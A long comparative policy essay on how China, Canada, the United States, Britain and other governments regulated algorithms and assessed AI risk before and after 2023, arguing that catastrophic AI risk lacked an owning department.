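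The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security signed the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules required labels, checks on what users asked for and what the system produced, and security assessments for tools that might affect national security or the nation's image. They already covered language models offered over the internet. The officials who wrote them worried mainly that people would use AI to deceive the public, and set no tests of whether a developer could control its model.

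Both sets of rules used an *algorithm registry*, a database in which companies have to describe certain algorithms to the government. A company had ten working days after launching a service to register any algorithm able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. It had to list the datasets it had used, state whether they included biometric or other personal information, and submit its own security assessment. The government published only part of what it received. According to a press report that Sheehan cites, officials at one meeting with ByteDance understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff used metaphors instead.

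A registry like this could have helped a government track increasingly capable AI by showing officials who was building what, and from which data. But registration depended on influence over the public, so a program that recommended parenting tips could qualify, while a much more capable model that only its developers used would not.

### Where catastrophic AI risk could have entered

Suppose in December 2022 a company in Hangzhou has trained a very capable model for its own researchers, and one of them fears that a later version might escape their control. Because the model has no outside users, the company probably has nothing to register with the Cyberspace Administration. CAICT might test the model if the company asked, but it has no standard test for this danger and cannot force the company to accept testing. Under the 2021 norms, which cover research, the company should plainly keep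 the system under control, but the company itself would decide whether it had done so.

Nobody appears to have forbidden officials from asking about the loss of control of AI. Sheehan describes Chinese debate on AI regulation as unusually open, partly because the subject was technical and new, although participants avoided contradicting President Xi Jinping. An official who raised the issue could also have quoted Xi, who used a speech in 2018 to call for AI that was "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable".

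"Controllable" has several possible meanings, so this may not have been an early order to prevent AI from escaping human control. An engineer might take the word to mean that operators can stop a system, and a censor that the party can influence what the system shows people. An industrial planner might think of dependence on foreign suppliers. In a passage quoted by Zeng, Xi said that core AI technologies must be "firmly in our own hands". The State Council had used almost the same three adjectives in the 2017 plan, so Xi may have been repeating an established phrase.

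The word translated as "safe [or secure]" is *anquan* (安全), which can cover a robot injuring someone, a stolen password or a threat to the state, depending on the context. Companies submit a self-assessment of *anquan* to the registry, and the Cyberspace Administration's work on detecting banned material came under "content *anquan*". An official told to make AI *anquan* could therefore check for forbidden content and honestly report that she had done the job.

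Different bodies could also use the word *anquan* while having different dangers in mind. A white paper on AI standards treated safety, ethics and privacy largely as matters of public confidence. DigiChina's *Translation* of an extract argues that AI can develop only if people trust that its benefits far outweigh its harms. American and European officials also rarely asked about catastrophic risk, even though they had separate words for safety and security, so the Chinese word can't explain much by itself. It may even have made catastrophic risk easier to take up later, since a body already responsible for *anquan* could add loss of control to its work without asking for a new remit.

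Someone from the science ministry or a university could also have suggested a clause on the loss of control of advanced AI while a regulation was being drafted. The Cyberspace Administration normally sends a draft to its own bureaus and then to other relevant ministries, invites public comments, and consults the ministries again. It may speak to more than 100 experts about a single regulation. The worker protections show that a subject raised by outsiders could get into a regulation, but they had a popular article, identifiable victims and several years of research by sociologists behind them, whereas catastrophic AI risk had no victims to write about.

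Chinese ministries compete to have central leaders adopt their proposals, so they have most reason to claim subjects that those leaders already care about or that the public is complaining about. Before 2023 catastrophic AI risk was neither, which may also explain why competition didn't lead any ministry to take responsibility for it.

### Rival ministries or party priorities?

The party arguably sets the priorities in China and leaves the ministries to work out the details. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, won the leading role in AI regulation because its original job, controlling online content, was one of the party's main concerns. Sheehan calls information control the first and overriding goal of the early AI rules. Xi's "common prosperity" campaign to reduce inequality also helps explain why officials were willing to confront large companies over competition and delivery work.

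Other evidence suggests that the ministries did more than fill in details. State media did not describe Xi as directing the AI rules, and Sheehan traces many provisions to academics, journalists and companies. Ministries also put subjects on the party leadership's agenda. In December 2020 the Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that needed new law, and Sheehan credits the Cyberspace Administration, which had worked on both for several years, with getting them onto the list. Similarly, party leaders issued the science ministry's ethics document under their own name.

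*State, society, and market*, by Chen and Xu, criticises explaining every Chinese policy by the party's wish to stay in power. On that reasoning, the party makes rules that help the economy because growth keeps it popular, and rules that benefit ordinary people because contented citizens don't rebel. Chen and Xu argue that companies and public opinion also shaped the rules, using child protection and content regulation as their cases. Explaining policies by the remits of the ministries that made them is open to the same criticism.

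Remits seem to explain fairly well which questions each body asked, while party priorities better explain which of those questions led to binding rules. The three bodies asked different questions in 2021, which we would not expect if party priorities had settled everything. But the main binding rules on AI began with the party's concern about online content, whereas remits alone would have given each body's main questions a similar chance of becoming rules. Catastrophic AI risk lacked both kinds of support, since no body was clearly responsible for studying it and no leader had unambiguously asked for rules on it.

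### The division of roles since 2023

The three bodies still divide AI governance, but their roles have changed. In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission and made the science ministry its office, which brought the ministry closer to party leaders and moved it further from domestic regulation. According to Sheehan, leaders put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT's release, but never announced it. The Cyberspace Administration remains the main regulator and has turned the registry into something closer to a licensing system for generative AI. In 2025 two bodies under it published a framework of AI risks that gives considerable attention to loss of human control, and one of them has since set up a working group on AI safety and security. The industry ministry led work on the final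 rules for ethics reviews, which the science ministry had first promoted. Sheehan recommends that American officials planning talks with China speak to the science ministry about AI's long-term effects and to the Cyberspace Administration about mandatory tests of advanced models.

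## Rules for the state's own use of algorithms

China's early rules on algorithms applied to companies that served the public. Several other governments first set rules for how their own departments could use algorithms, years before any binding law on AI companies took effect.

This was partly because a treasury or budget office already controls how departments spend money and run their computers, so it can issue new instructions without asking the legislature for a law or negotiating with industry. Canadian officials consulted on such instructions in 2018 and launched them in March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Canada's bill on AI companies went to Parliament in June 2022 and lapsed in January 2025.

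Governments also had a good reason to start with rules for their own use of algorithms. Someone who distrusts a bank's software can switch banks, but there is only one tax authority. Officials in many countries already had to give reasons for refusing someone a benefit, so it was natural to ask how that duty applied when a program made the refusal.

Rules on state use apply to agencies that rely on AI systems, while rules on developers apply to companies that build or sell them, whoever the customer is. Canada kept the two separate. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, points out that the bill, as drafted, did not cover the government's own AI.

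### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board is the committee of the Canadian cabinet that oversees spending and administration. Its Secretariat wrote the Directive on Automated Decision-Making under an existing law, the Financial Administration Act. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes its job as giving government-wide direction on data, information technology, security, privacy and access to information.

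The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), the version in force before 2023, covered any system or statistical model that a department used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests. The system didn't have to involve AI, so a simple scoring formula could count. But the directive applied only to services for people outside government, and only to systems in production that a department had developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It excluded national security systems and systems in test environments.

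A department had to go through four steps:

1. Before putting a system into use, the senior official responsible for the programme completed a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.
2. The answers produced a score, which placed the system at one of four levels.
3. The official carried out the duties for that level and published the results of the assessment.
4. The department then monitored the system's decisions, told people how to challenge them, and updated the assessment if the system changed.

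The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and impact account for nearly two-thirds of the risk points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points can take 15 per cent off its risk score. The Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so unknown risks are scored as low.

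The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Each level covers a quarter of the scale, and the main duties before 2023 were these:

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone | None required |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert, or publication in a journal | The system may decide alone | None required |
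| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | As for Level II | A person must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts, or publication in a journal | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

### A benefits system at each level

Employment insurance pays Canadians who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the payment. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, this happens about 300,000 times a year, with more than 1.7 million cases during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" cases without a full recalculation, except for random checks and cases where the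 claimant inquired.

The department gave this system 30 points, which put it at Level I. Of these, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information. The effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment added one point each, because the department judged them all small or non-existent. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed unemployment benefits.

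Some of the answers suggest that nobody checked the form closely. To explain why the system would have little effect on people's rights, the department pasted in a paragraph about clearing the backlog, which it had also used for several other questions. It said in one answer that the system would connect to other IT systems and in another that it had no such connections. The second answer earned it a mitigation point. The department did identify the worst case, in which the model closes the file of somebody who is owed more money. But at Level I, it needed no outside review and didn't have to tell claimants about the model.

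Suppose the department then built a model to decide who qualifies for benefits. A score of 60 points on the 2026 scale, or 36 per cent, would put the model at Level II. The department would have to consult an expert and tell applicants about the automation, but the model could still refuse people by itself. A score of 95, or 56 per cent, would put it at Level III. An official would have to make each final decision, and the department would have to explain every refusal to the applicant. At 130 points, or 77 per cent, the system would be at Level IV and need the Treasury Board's approval.

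If the department earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the discount for mitigation would lower its score from 95 to about 81, or 48 per cent. The system would then drop to Level II, where a person does not have to make the final decision. Good record-keeping and privacy protection could therefore help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision.

It is hard to tell how well departments complied. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported in April 2024 that the public register held only 18 assessments. The Treasury Board replied that many government uses of AI had no direct effect on individuals or businesses, so the directive didn't apply to them. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a count of the systems that needed an assessment, so the compliance rate can't be calculated.

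A broader register followed in November 2025, covering more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems and found that 86 per cent were for internal use, which supports the Treasury Board's explanation. They also argue that the entries present AI as reliable equipment and leave out the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using it.

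### American inventories and the missing paperwork

President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set nine principles for AI in American federal agencies, including that it should be lawful, accurate, secure and regularly monitored. Every year each agency had to publish a list of its uses of AI and plan how to fix any that conflicted with the principles. The order exempted the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. It also excluded AI research and development, and AI inside common commercial products.

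The best evidence on what agencies did is the late-2022 search by Lawrence and colleagues, which covered this order, the 2019 order on AI leadership and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Their headline says they could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the 45 requirements as met, but the figure in their detailed breakdown is only about 27 per cent. Agencies had missed another 16 per cent, and the public record didn't show whether they had met the remaining 58 per cent.

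Only 13 per cent of the requirements in the order on the government's own AI were verified as met, against 39 per cent for the leadership order. The Act had four requirements with deadlines, and officials met none of them. One required the White House budget office, which was in charge of other agencies' compliance, to issue guidance by October 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI.

Only five agencies, including the health department, had published the plan for regulating AI that the leadership order required. The health department listed 11 relevant laws and four regulations it intended to make. The transportation department, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had not published a plan.

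Lawrence and colleagues counted the missing inventories in several ways, because the order didn't make clear which agencies had to file one:

| Agencies examined | Number | Without a published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the fairest test, since an agency with no AI might reasonably have filed nothing. The inventories that appeared were patchy. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it used on travellers, even though it had a public website about the system. The housing department reported no AI, although an earlier survey had found some there. The weather and oceans agency, by contrast, listed 36 uses.

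Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff and leadership, but they don't rule out other explanations. Trump signed the order after losing the 2020 election, so agencies may have expected it not to last. They may also have ignored it because it seemed far from their main work, which would fit the argument about remits. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the findings came out in December 2022, which suggests that some had needed only prompting.

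Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 reported AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, about five times the 2023 total. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives nearly the same number of uses but attributes them to 56 agencies, so the number of agencies that took part is uncertain.

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, which required them to report on testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation. The Trump administration had narrowed the category from AI that significantly influences a decision to AI that is the main basis for one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, nine of them in law enforcement at the justice department.

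### New York, New Zealand, Britain and the Netherlands

In December 2017, New York City's council voted to set up a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decisions, after dropping an earlier plan to make agencies publish their source code. Agencies did not have to follow the task force's recommendations. The group reported in November 2019, and some members complained publicly that the city had not told them which systems its agencies used. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the group's breakdown largely to disagreement over what counted as an algorithmic decision system.

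New Zealand's statistics office launched an Algorithm Charter in July 2020, with 21 agencies as its first signatories. They promised to explain in plain language how algorithms informed their decisions, to check for bias and to keep people in charge of oversight. They were to rate each algorithm by the likelihood and severity of unintended harm, and to apply the charter first where both were high. The charter was voluntary and had no penalties, and no official compliance rate appears to exist.

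Britain's transparency standard, which grew out of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's report on bias, gave public bodies a template for describing their algorithms. The Cabinet Office published it in November 2021, and the government said in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. A parliamentary committee found only 33 records on the public website in January 2025 and, as in Canada, nobody knew how many there should have been.

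The Dutch government had the strongest reason to regulate its own use of algorithms. From 2013 its tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money that many could not repay. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since the authority also reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small paperwork errors.

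That year the interior ministry commissioned a method for assessing how an algorithm might affect fundamental rights. Public bodies later tried it on 15 algorithms, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Report publication*. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. An audit earlier in 2022 had found that six of nine government algorithms failed basic requirements, such as controls on bias and data security. The auditors examined the systems directly, so their small sample is better evidence of how departments behaved than a count of published forms.

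### What these offices could ask

These measures all focused on an agency using a system and the people its decisions affect. That focus was sensible for finding harms like the Dutch one, but a model can be dangerous before any agency uses it.

Suppose that in 2022 a Canadian federal laboratory trained a model that turned out to be good at planning cyberattacks. The directive wouldn't have applied, because the model was still in testing and made no decisions about clients. If the immigration department later used the model to sort visa applications, officials would have assessed its effects on applicants. The item in the 2026 questionnaire that comes closest to covering the cyberattack skills concerns the risk that somebody exploits the system, which an official would probably take to mean cheating on a visa application. Those skills would matter just as much if the government never used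 the model to sort visas.

The directive's Level IV is for administrative decisions with effects that are "irreversible, and are perpetual", such as a permit that lets a company destroy a wetland. Those words could also describe a lasting loss of human control, but an official who used the model only to schedule appointments would have no reason to choose Level IV, however capable the model was.

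In its third review of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat looked for "blind spots" in the rules and judged them by whether they weakened transparency, accountability and fairness. The amended directive no longer applies only to services for people outside government, and it requires departments to publish expert reviews or summaries of them. These changes served the directive's original purpose better, but it still excludes systems in test environments.

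In the United States, the budget office guided agencies both on regulating AI outside government, through M-21-06, and on using AI themselves, under Executive Order 13960. Neither document covered a model that a company was still training and that no agency used or had the power to regulate. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a budget office memorandum, keeps this division by excluding regulation of AI use outside the agencies. It requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI if it can't reduce the risks properly, which protects the agency's clients but doesn't stop the developer from training the model.

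A government can still learn about software as a customer. The Canadian directive gave the state the right to test a supplier's software, including software the supplier kept secret from others, when an audit or investigation required it. Officials could have used this right to examine a worrying model, but only if they had thought to do so and the supplier had sold the model for use in government decisions.

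### Did registers and assessments build useful skills?

Defenders of these measures can reply that governments needed a first step, and that officials who learned to list their AI systems, rate the risks and name a person responsible would be better prepared for stricter rules later.

American agencies' compliance with AI planning requirements improved. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 86 per cent of large agencies had filed AI compliance plans, or statements that they used no AI, by October 2024. In an earlier study, only 12 per cent of agencies had published the plans required under the 2019 order. The comparison favours the later effort, because the earlier study included small regulators, and the newer requirement had clearer deadlines and more White House attention. Practice probably explains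 some of the gain, but the two studies can't show how much.

Canadian officials described a similar change to the World Privacy Forum, a research group. They said the early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or social effects. In the group's *AI Governance on the Ground*, they credit teams from several disciplines with better assessments at the immigration department. That department accounts for nearly half of the published assessments, so its experience may not have spread far.

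Administrative skills, such as keeping records and getting answers from other departments, are the most likely to carry over. They are useful for almost any rule, and their absence explains much of what went wrong before 2022. But finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or would resist being switched off, requires people who can run experiments on it. Wang and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the agencies' publicly named chief AI officers already held another senior post, often as head of information technology or data, and that only one agency had brought in someone from outside government.

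Inventories also cover only the AI that agencies already have or plan to use. Even if every American agency had filed a perfect inventory in 2022, the White House would have known about the use of facial recognition at the border, but not which companies were training more capable models or what those models could do.

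## A risk without an owner: national risk assessments and transformative AI

An inventory of algorithms covers what a government owns or uses. Many governments also produce a *national risk assessment*, a periodic ranking of the emergencies they should prepare for, whoever causes them, usually with a department responsible for each. Catastrophic AI risk would seem to belong in it.

An unassigned risk is one that no office has the job of assessing or preparing for. From outside, it looks much like a risk that officials have assessed and judged small, because in both cases there is no plan and no money. But officials who judged a risk small can produce a scenario, an estimate and their reasons, and they can revise the estimate when the evidence changes. An unassigned risk has no estimate to revise. If somebody had made a low estimate of AI risk in 2018, an official might have raised it when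 OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020.

### How a risk gets onto the British list

British officials produce a classified National Security Risk Assessment every two years. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, then publishes a shorter version for the public, the National Risk Register. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of a committee that had read one of the two classified versions, describes the procedure in detail:

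1. Each department looks for risks in its own field. The environment department looks for environmental ones, for example.
2. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the likeliest outcome and the worst possible one.
3. Expert groups challenge the scenario. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's team of emergency planners, organises them.
4. The department fills in a template, and the scenario receives a score from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next two years and another from 1 to 5 for its impact.
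5. Scientific advisers, senior officials and ministers review the results and sign them off.
6. A lead department takes responsibility for planning, and its minister answers for the plan.

In the invented memo of 2019, the emergency planners asked which ministry would put the risk forward. Real planners would have had good reason to ask. A chart in the Lords report, based on letters from the Cabinet Office, starts with the rule that "each risk in the risk register is identified by a risk owning department". A danger that no department regards as its own therefore drops out at the first step, before anyone has estimated how likely or harmful it is.

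But in Britain the digital and business departments shared AI policy, so either could have proposed a scenario about losing control of an advanced system. The business department was also willing to plan for disasters that nobody alive had seen. In September 2021 it published a strategy for severe space weather, meaning solar storms that can disable satellites and power grids. The largest storm on record struck in 1859. Officials in the same department were working on the national AI strategy, which also came out in September 2021.

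Solar storms were easier to add to the list. Scientists understand the physics, and there was one historical example to build a scenario from. Listing them also didn't conflict with any minister's efforts to attract an industry to Britain, as listing AI could. So the lack of a lead department can't be the whole reason that AI stayed off the list. A department responsible for AI as an industry didn't regard AI's worst outcomes as part of its job, or didn't want to.

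### How the scores would have treated AI

If a department had put AI forward, the scoring would probably have placed it at the bottom of the list. In 2019, someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent over 50 years, spread evenly, would have had to enter 0.2 per cent, because the assessment covered only the next two years. Most people who worried about advanced AI expected the danger to come later, so their figure would have been even lower. The 2017 register covered five years, which would have helped only slightly. One set of proposals for British policy, written in 2019, called for at least 20 years.

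The impact scale also had a ceiling. Each extra point on either scale stood for a tenfold increase, so the scales could compare risks of very different sizes, but only up to 5. Here is a simplified example that counts only deaths and assumes that a 5 for impact starts at 1,000 of them:

| | Likelihood score | Deaths | Impact score needed | Impact score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
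| AI disaster | 1 | 10 million | 9 | 5 |

The flood is a thousand times likelier, but the AI disaster kills a million times as many people, so its expected death toll is a thousand times higher. Because the scale stops at 5, the AI disaster counts as only 1,000 deaths, and its expected toll appears to be a tenth of the flood's. Officials placed risks on a grid instead of multiplying the scores, and also scored economic, environmental and other damage. Still, the House of Lords committee concluded that the system was biased against unlikely but very harmful risks.

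Politicians had little reason to correct this bias. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, from a Cambridge centre for risk and evidence communication, told the committee that governments have little incentive to prepare for any one major disaster, because it is unlikely to happen during their term. Preparing for a risk can therefore go unrewarded even when the risk has been assigned.

### COVID-19 had an owner

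Britain's experience with COVID-19 is a good reason not to expect too much from assigning a risk to a lead department. The health department led on pandemics, and the government had ranked pandemic flu among its most serious risks since 2010. In the 2017 risk register, officials estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that other new infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, could kill up to 100. By mid-November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

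Officials had run an exercise in 2016 on an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. But Roger Hargreaves, who headed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Lords there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic meant flu. Piers Millett, another witness, recalled that senior policymakers were incredulous at the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions.

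The health department's ownership of pandemic risk may even have made other departments less careful. Charlotte Pickles, who ran the think tank Reform, said some of them had done almost no planning for the effects of a pandemic on their own work. The Secretariat couldn't make them plan, because it had no power to audit their plans. The same might have happened if a department had owned an AI risk in 2019. That department would probably have written its scenario about a kind of failure it already knew, such as a biased algorithm or a driverless car crash, and other departments would have assumed it was dealing with the subject.

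### The register before and after 2023

The Cabinet Office published its first risk register in 2008 and its last before 2023 in December 2020. None of these editions had an entry for AI. However, the full assessment is secret, so a scenario about advanced AI could have existed in a classified file. The Lords committee read the less sensitive version in 2021 and agreed not to discuss its contents, though it complained that much of the secrecy was unnecessary.

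AI first appeared in the August 2023 register. The Cabinet Office listed it among the "chronic" risks, which build up slowly, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials scored the 89 acute risks but not the chronic ones, so AI received no score for likelihood or impact. Their examples of harm from AI were more misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness, which are far less severe than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. In January 2025 the government published a register of acute risks only, and later that year it covered chronic risks in a separate analysis.

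By August 2023 AI had a clearer owner. The government had created a science and technology department in February and a taskforce on the most capable models in April. Both existed before the entry was added, as we would expect from a procedure that starts with departments. But ChatGPT was released before either was created, and it could have led ministers to create the taskforce and, separately, officials to add the entry.

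### The Lords report and the chief risk officer

If risks are missed because no department puts them forward, one remedy is to give someone the job of finding them. Many large companies have a chief risk officer who checks that every serious risk has an owner. In June 2021, *Future proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed that the government appoint one too. It counted AI among the extreme risks facing the country. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, also names AI, and argues that pandemics and emerging technologies may threaten the world as gravely as climate change does. Outsiders were raising the risk from AI, but the government's procedure had no step at which they could submit it.

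The Lords committee published its report that December. The House had asked it to consider "disruptive national hazards", and it took oral evidence from 85 witnesses, some of whom spoke about AI. Its members included Martin Rees, an astronomer who had written about technological threats to humanity. According to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), another member had joined hoping the committee would address existential risks, particularly from new technologies such as AI.

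The committee's recommendations were mostly about resilience, the ability to cope with and recover from almost any shock, foreseen or not. This is a reasonable way to prepare for risks that nobody lists, since spare hospital beds and well-trained local emergency teams help in a flood, a pandemic or a cyberattack. They would also help after some accidents involving AI, but recovery plans work only if people are still able to carry them out, and they do little to stop a company from building something dangerous.

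In June 2021 the prime minister had announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy, which would scan the horizon for emerging technologies. The committee also noticed that there were no plans for this office's findings to inform the risk assessment. A different office compiled the assessment, though both belonged to the Cabinet Office.

Like the think tank, the committee wanted a government chief risk officer to run a new preparedness office. The officer could have assigned an unclaimed risk to a department and insisted on a scenario. That would have addressed the first step of the procedure, but not the two-year window or the ceiling on impact. A new officer with 130 risks to check, many of them with poor preparations in place, might also have left AI until last.

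Ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), but they didn't create the post. In December 2022 they instead announced a head of resilience to oversee emergency planning across departments. Hansard records a peer asking the following month what progress they had made.

### What the 2021 AI strategy promised

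British ministers made their clearest early statement about catastrophic AI risk in the *National AI Strategy* (2021), rather than in an emergency-planning document. They wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Non-aligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want.

The strategy gave "first focus" to the effects of existing systems. But it also described monitoring the technology's development as critical, and said that concern about AI safety was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. This went well beyond the American memorandum of 2020, in which the budget office concentrated on narrow AI.

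The strategy also made several promises to act, and the table compares four of them with two others. The last column comes from the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), an action plan that reviewed progress ten months later.

| Promise in September 2021 | Who was to do it | Timetable | Progress reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety | No office named | Six months | None |
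| Coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None given | None |
| Learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | No office named; to work with defence, national security and researchers | A year or more | None |
| Monitor AI progress more precisely and quickly | "The government" | None given | None |
| Publish a plan for checking AI systems | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Three months | Published |
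| Explain how the armed forces will use AI | Ministry of Defence | Three months | Published |

The Office for AI, the joint unit that promoted AI adoption, therefore came closest to owning the risk. Ministers mentioned no staff or budget for the task. One of the first activities they listed was evaluating "technical expertise in government", so they apparently didn't yet know whether Whitehall had people qualified to do the work.

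The action plan of July 2022 is several pages long and includes an AI crop map and a tax authority's plans for its own strategy, but it doesn't mention horizon scanning. On the same day, the Office for AI published its ideas for regulation. It wanted regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than low or hypothetical ones. The unit that was supposed to coordinate work on a risk most people considered hypothetical was therefore telling others to spend less time on such risks, though an official could defend this as good advice for regulators with limited budgets.

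The plan may have left out long-term risk for innocent reasons. It also leaves out a promised update to guidance on AI ethics in the public sector. A published document is easier to report than coordination among officials, and some of the work was to involve the security services, so it could have gone on in secret. Even so, the Office for AI does not appear to have published any assessment of long-term AI risk before 2023.

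Serious follow-up, as defined earlier, meant a named official, funding or a more detailed document within about two years. The government met this standard in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when it announced £100 million for a new taskforce on advanced models. There is no published sign of progress during the first 14 months, when the Office for AI had the task and there was no public excitement. Most likely, ministers meant the statement but gave the task to a unit that was busy with other work and had no deadline for this.

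### The American law of December 2022

The US Congress chose the risks first and then told officials to assess them. It passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill that became law on 23 December 2022. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced the original bill that summer, before ChatGPT's release, and had proposed giving the work to a committee of several agencies. In the final version, Congress gave it to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which responds to hurricanes, floods and other disasters.

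The two officials had to coordinate an assessment with other departments, report to Congress within a year and repeat the exercise every ten years. Congress wanted expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, far longer than the two years used in Britain. It named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. It also included deliberate or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies, but didn't name AI.

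Because of the word "development", the American assessors could consider a model that had never left the laboratory, whereas most duties in the EU's 2021 proposal depended on how a company sold or used a system.

The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the homeland security department and published it in October 2024, about ten months late. The assessment treated AI as one of six hazards. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could make other disasters worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. They also concluded that it might leave people without control over their own future. They could not estimate the probability of an AI disaster as reliably as astronomers estimate the probability of an asteroid impact.

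For the last week of 2022, an American department had a legal duty to study catastrophic risk from technologies such as AI. But Congress had made it responsible only for assessing the risk, not for the risk itself. Emergency managers could plan how to feed and shelter people after a catastrophe, as the Act required, but they had no power over a company training a dangerous model. The ten-year cycle also suits supervolcanoes better than AI, since only six years passed between the White House's first report on AI and the release of ChatGPT.

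### Asteroids and the office that looks for them

Asteroid impact, another risk of mass death that nobody alive has experienced, has had its own US government office since January 2016, when NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The office's job is to find asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth, issue warnings and coordinate government planning for an impact. Congress had provided $50 million for this work for 2016, more than ten times the amount at the start of Barack Obama's presidency in 2009.

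NASA was searching for near-Earth asteroids long before the office existed. In 1998 it set out to find nearly all those more than a kilometre across, and it had largely succeeded by about 2011. In 2005 Congress also told it to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. In 2013 a smaller asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The next year NASA's inspector general reported that a single executive was managing a loosely organised programme that had found only about 10 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres across.

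NASA had found around 40 per cent by the 2020 deadline, so it missed the target despite having an office. The main limits were money and telescopes. Most of the increase in funding came before 2016, so the office can't take much credit for it.

It did clarify who should act. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, the first test of a way to deflect one. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. The office already had rules for when to notify the rest of the government, and it issued updates until new observations reduced the chance to almost nothing. If an AI company had reported in 2019 that it had nearly lost control of a system, officials would probably have had to decide first which department was responsible.

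The obvious objection is that asteroids are a much easier risk to own. Astronomers can count them, calculate their paths decades ahead and check one another's results. Watching an asteroid doesn't change its course, and no ministry has an interest in promoting them. NASA also employed people who were already interested in looking for asteroids, so the task fitted its existing remit. None of this was true of AI in the digital and business ministries.

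Part of this objection confuses cause and effect. In the early 1990s astronomers had found only a small share of the large near-Earth asteroids, and we can count them today because governments paid for surveys. An office for advanced AI could also have begun a survey in 2016, recording which companies were trying to build general AI, how much computing power they used, and which of the White House's milestones their systems had passed.

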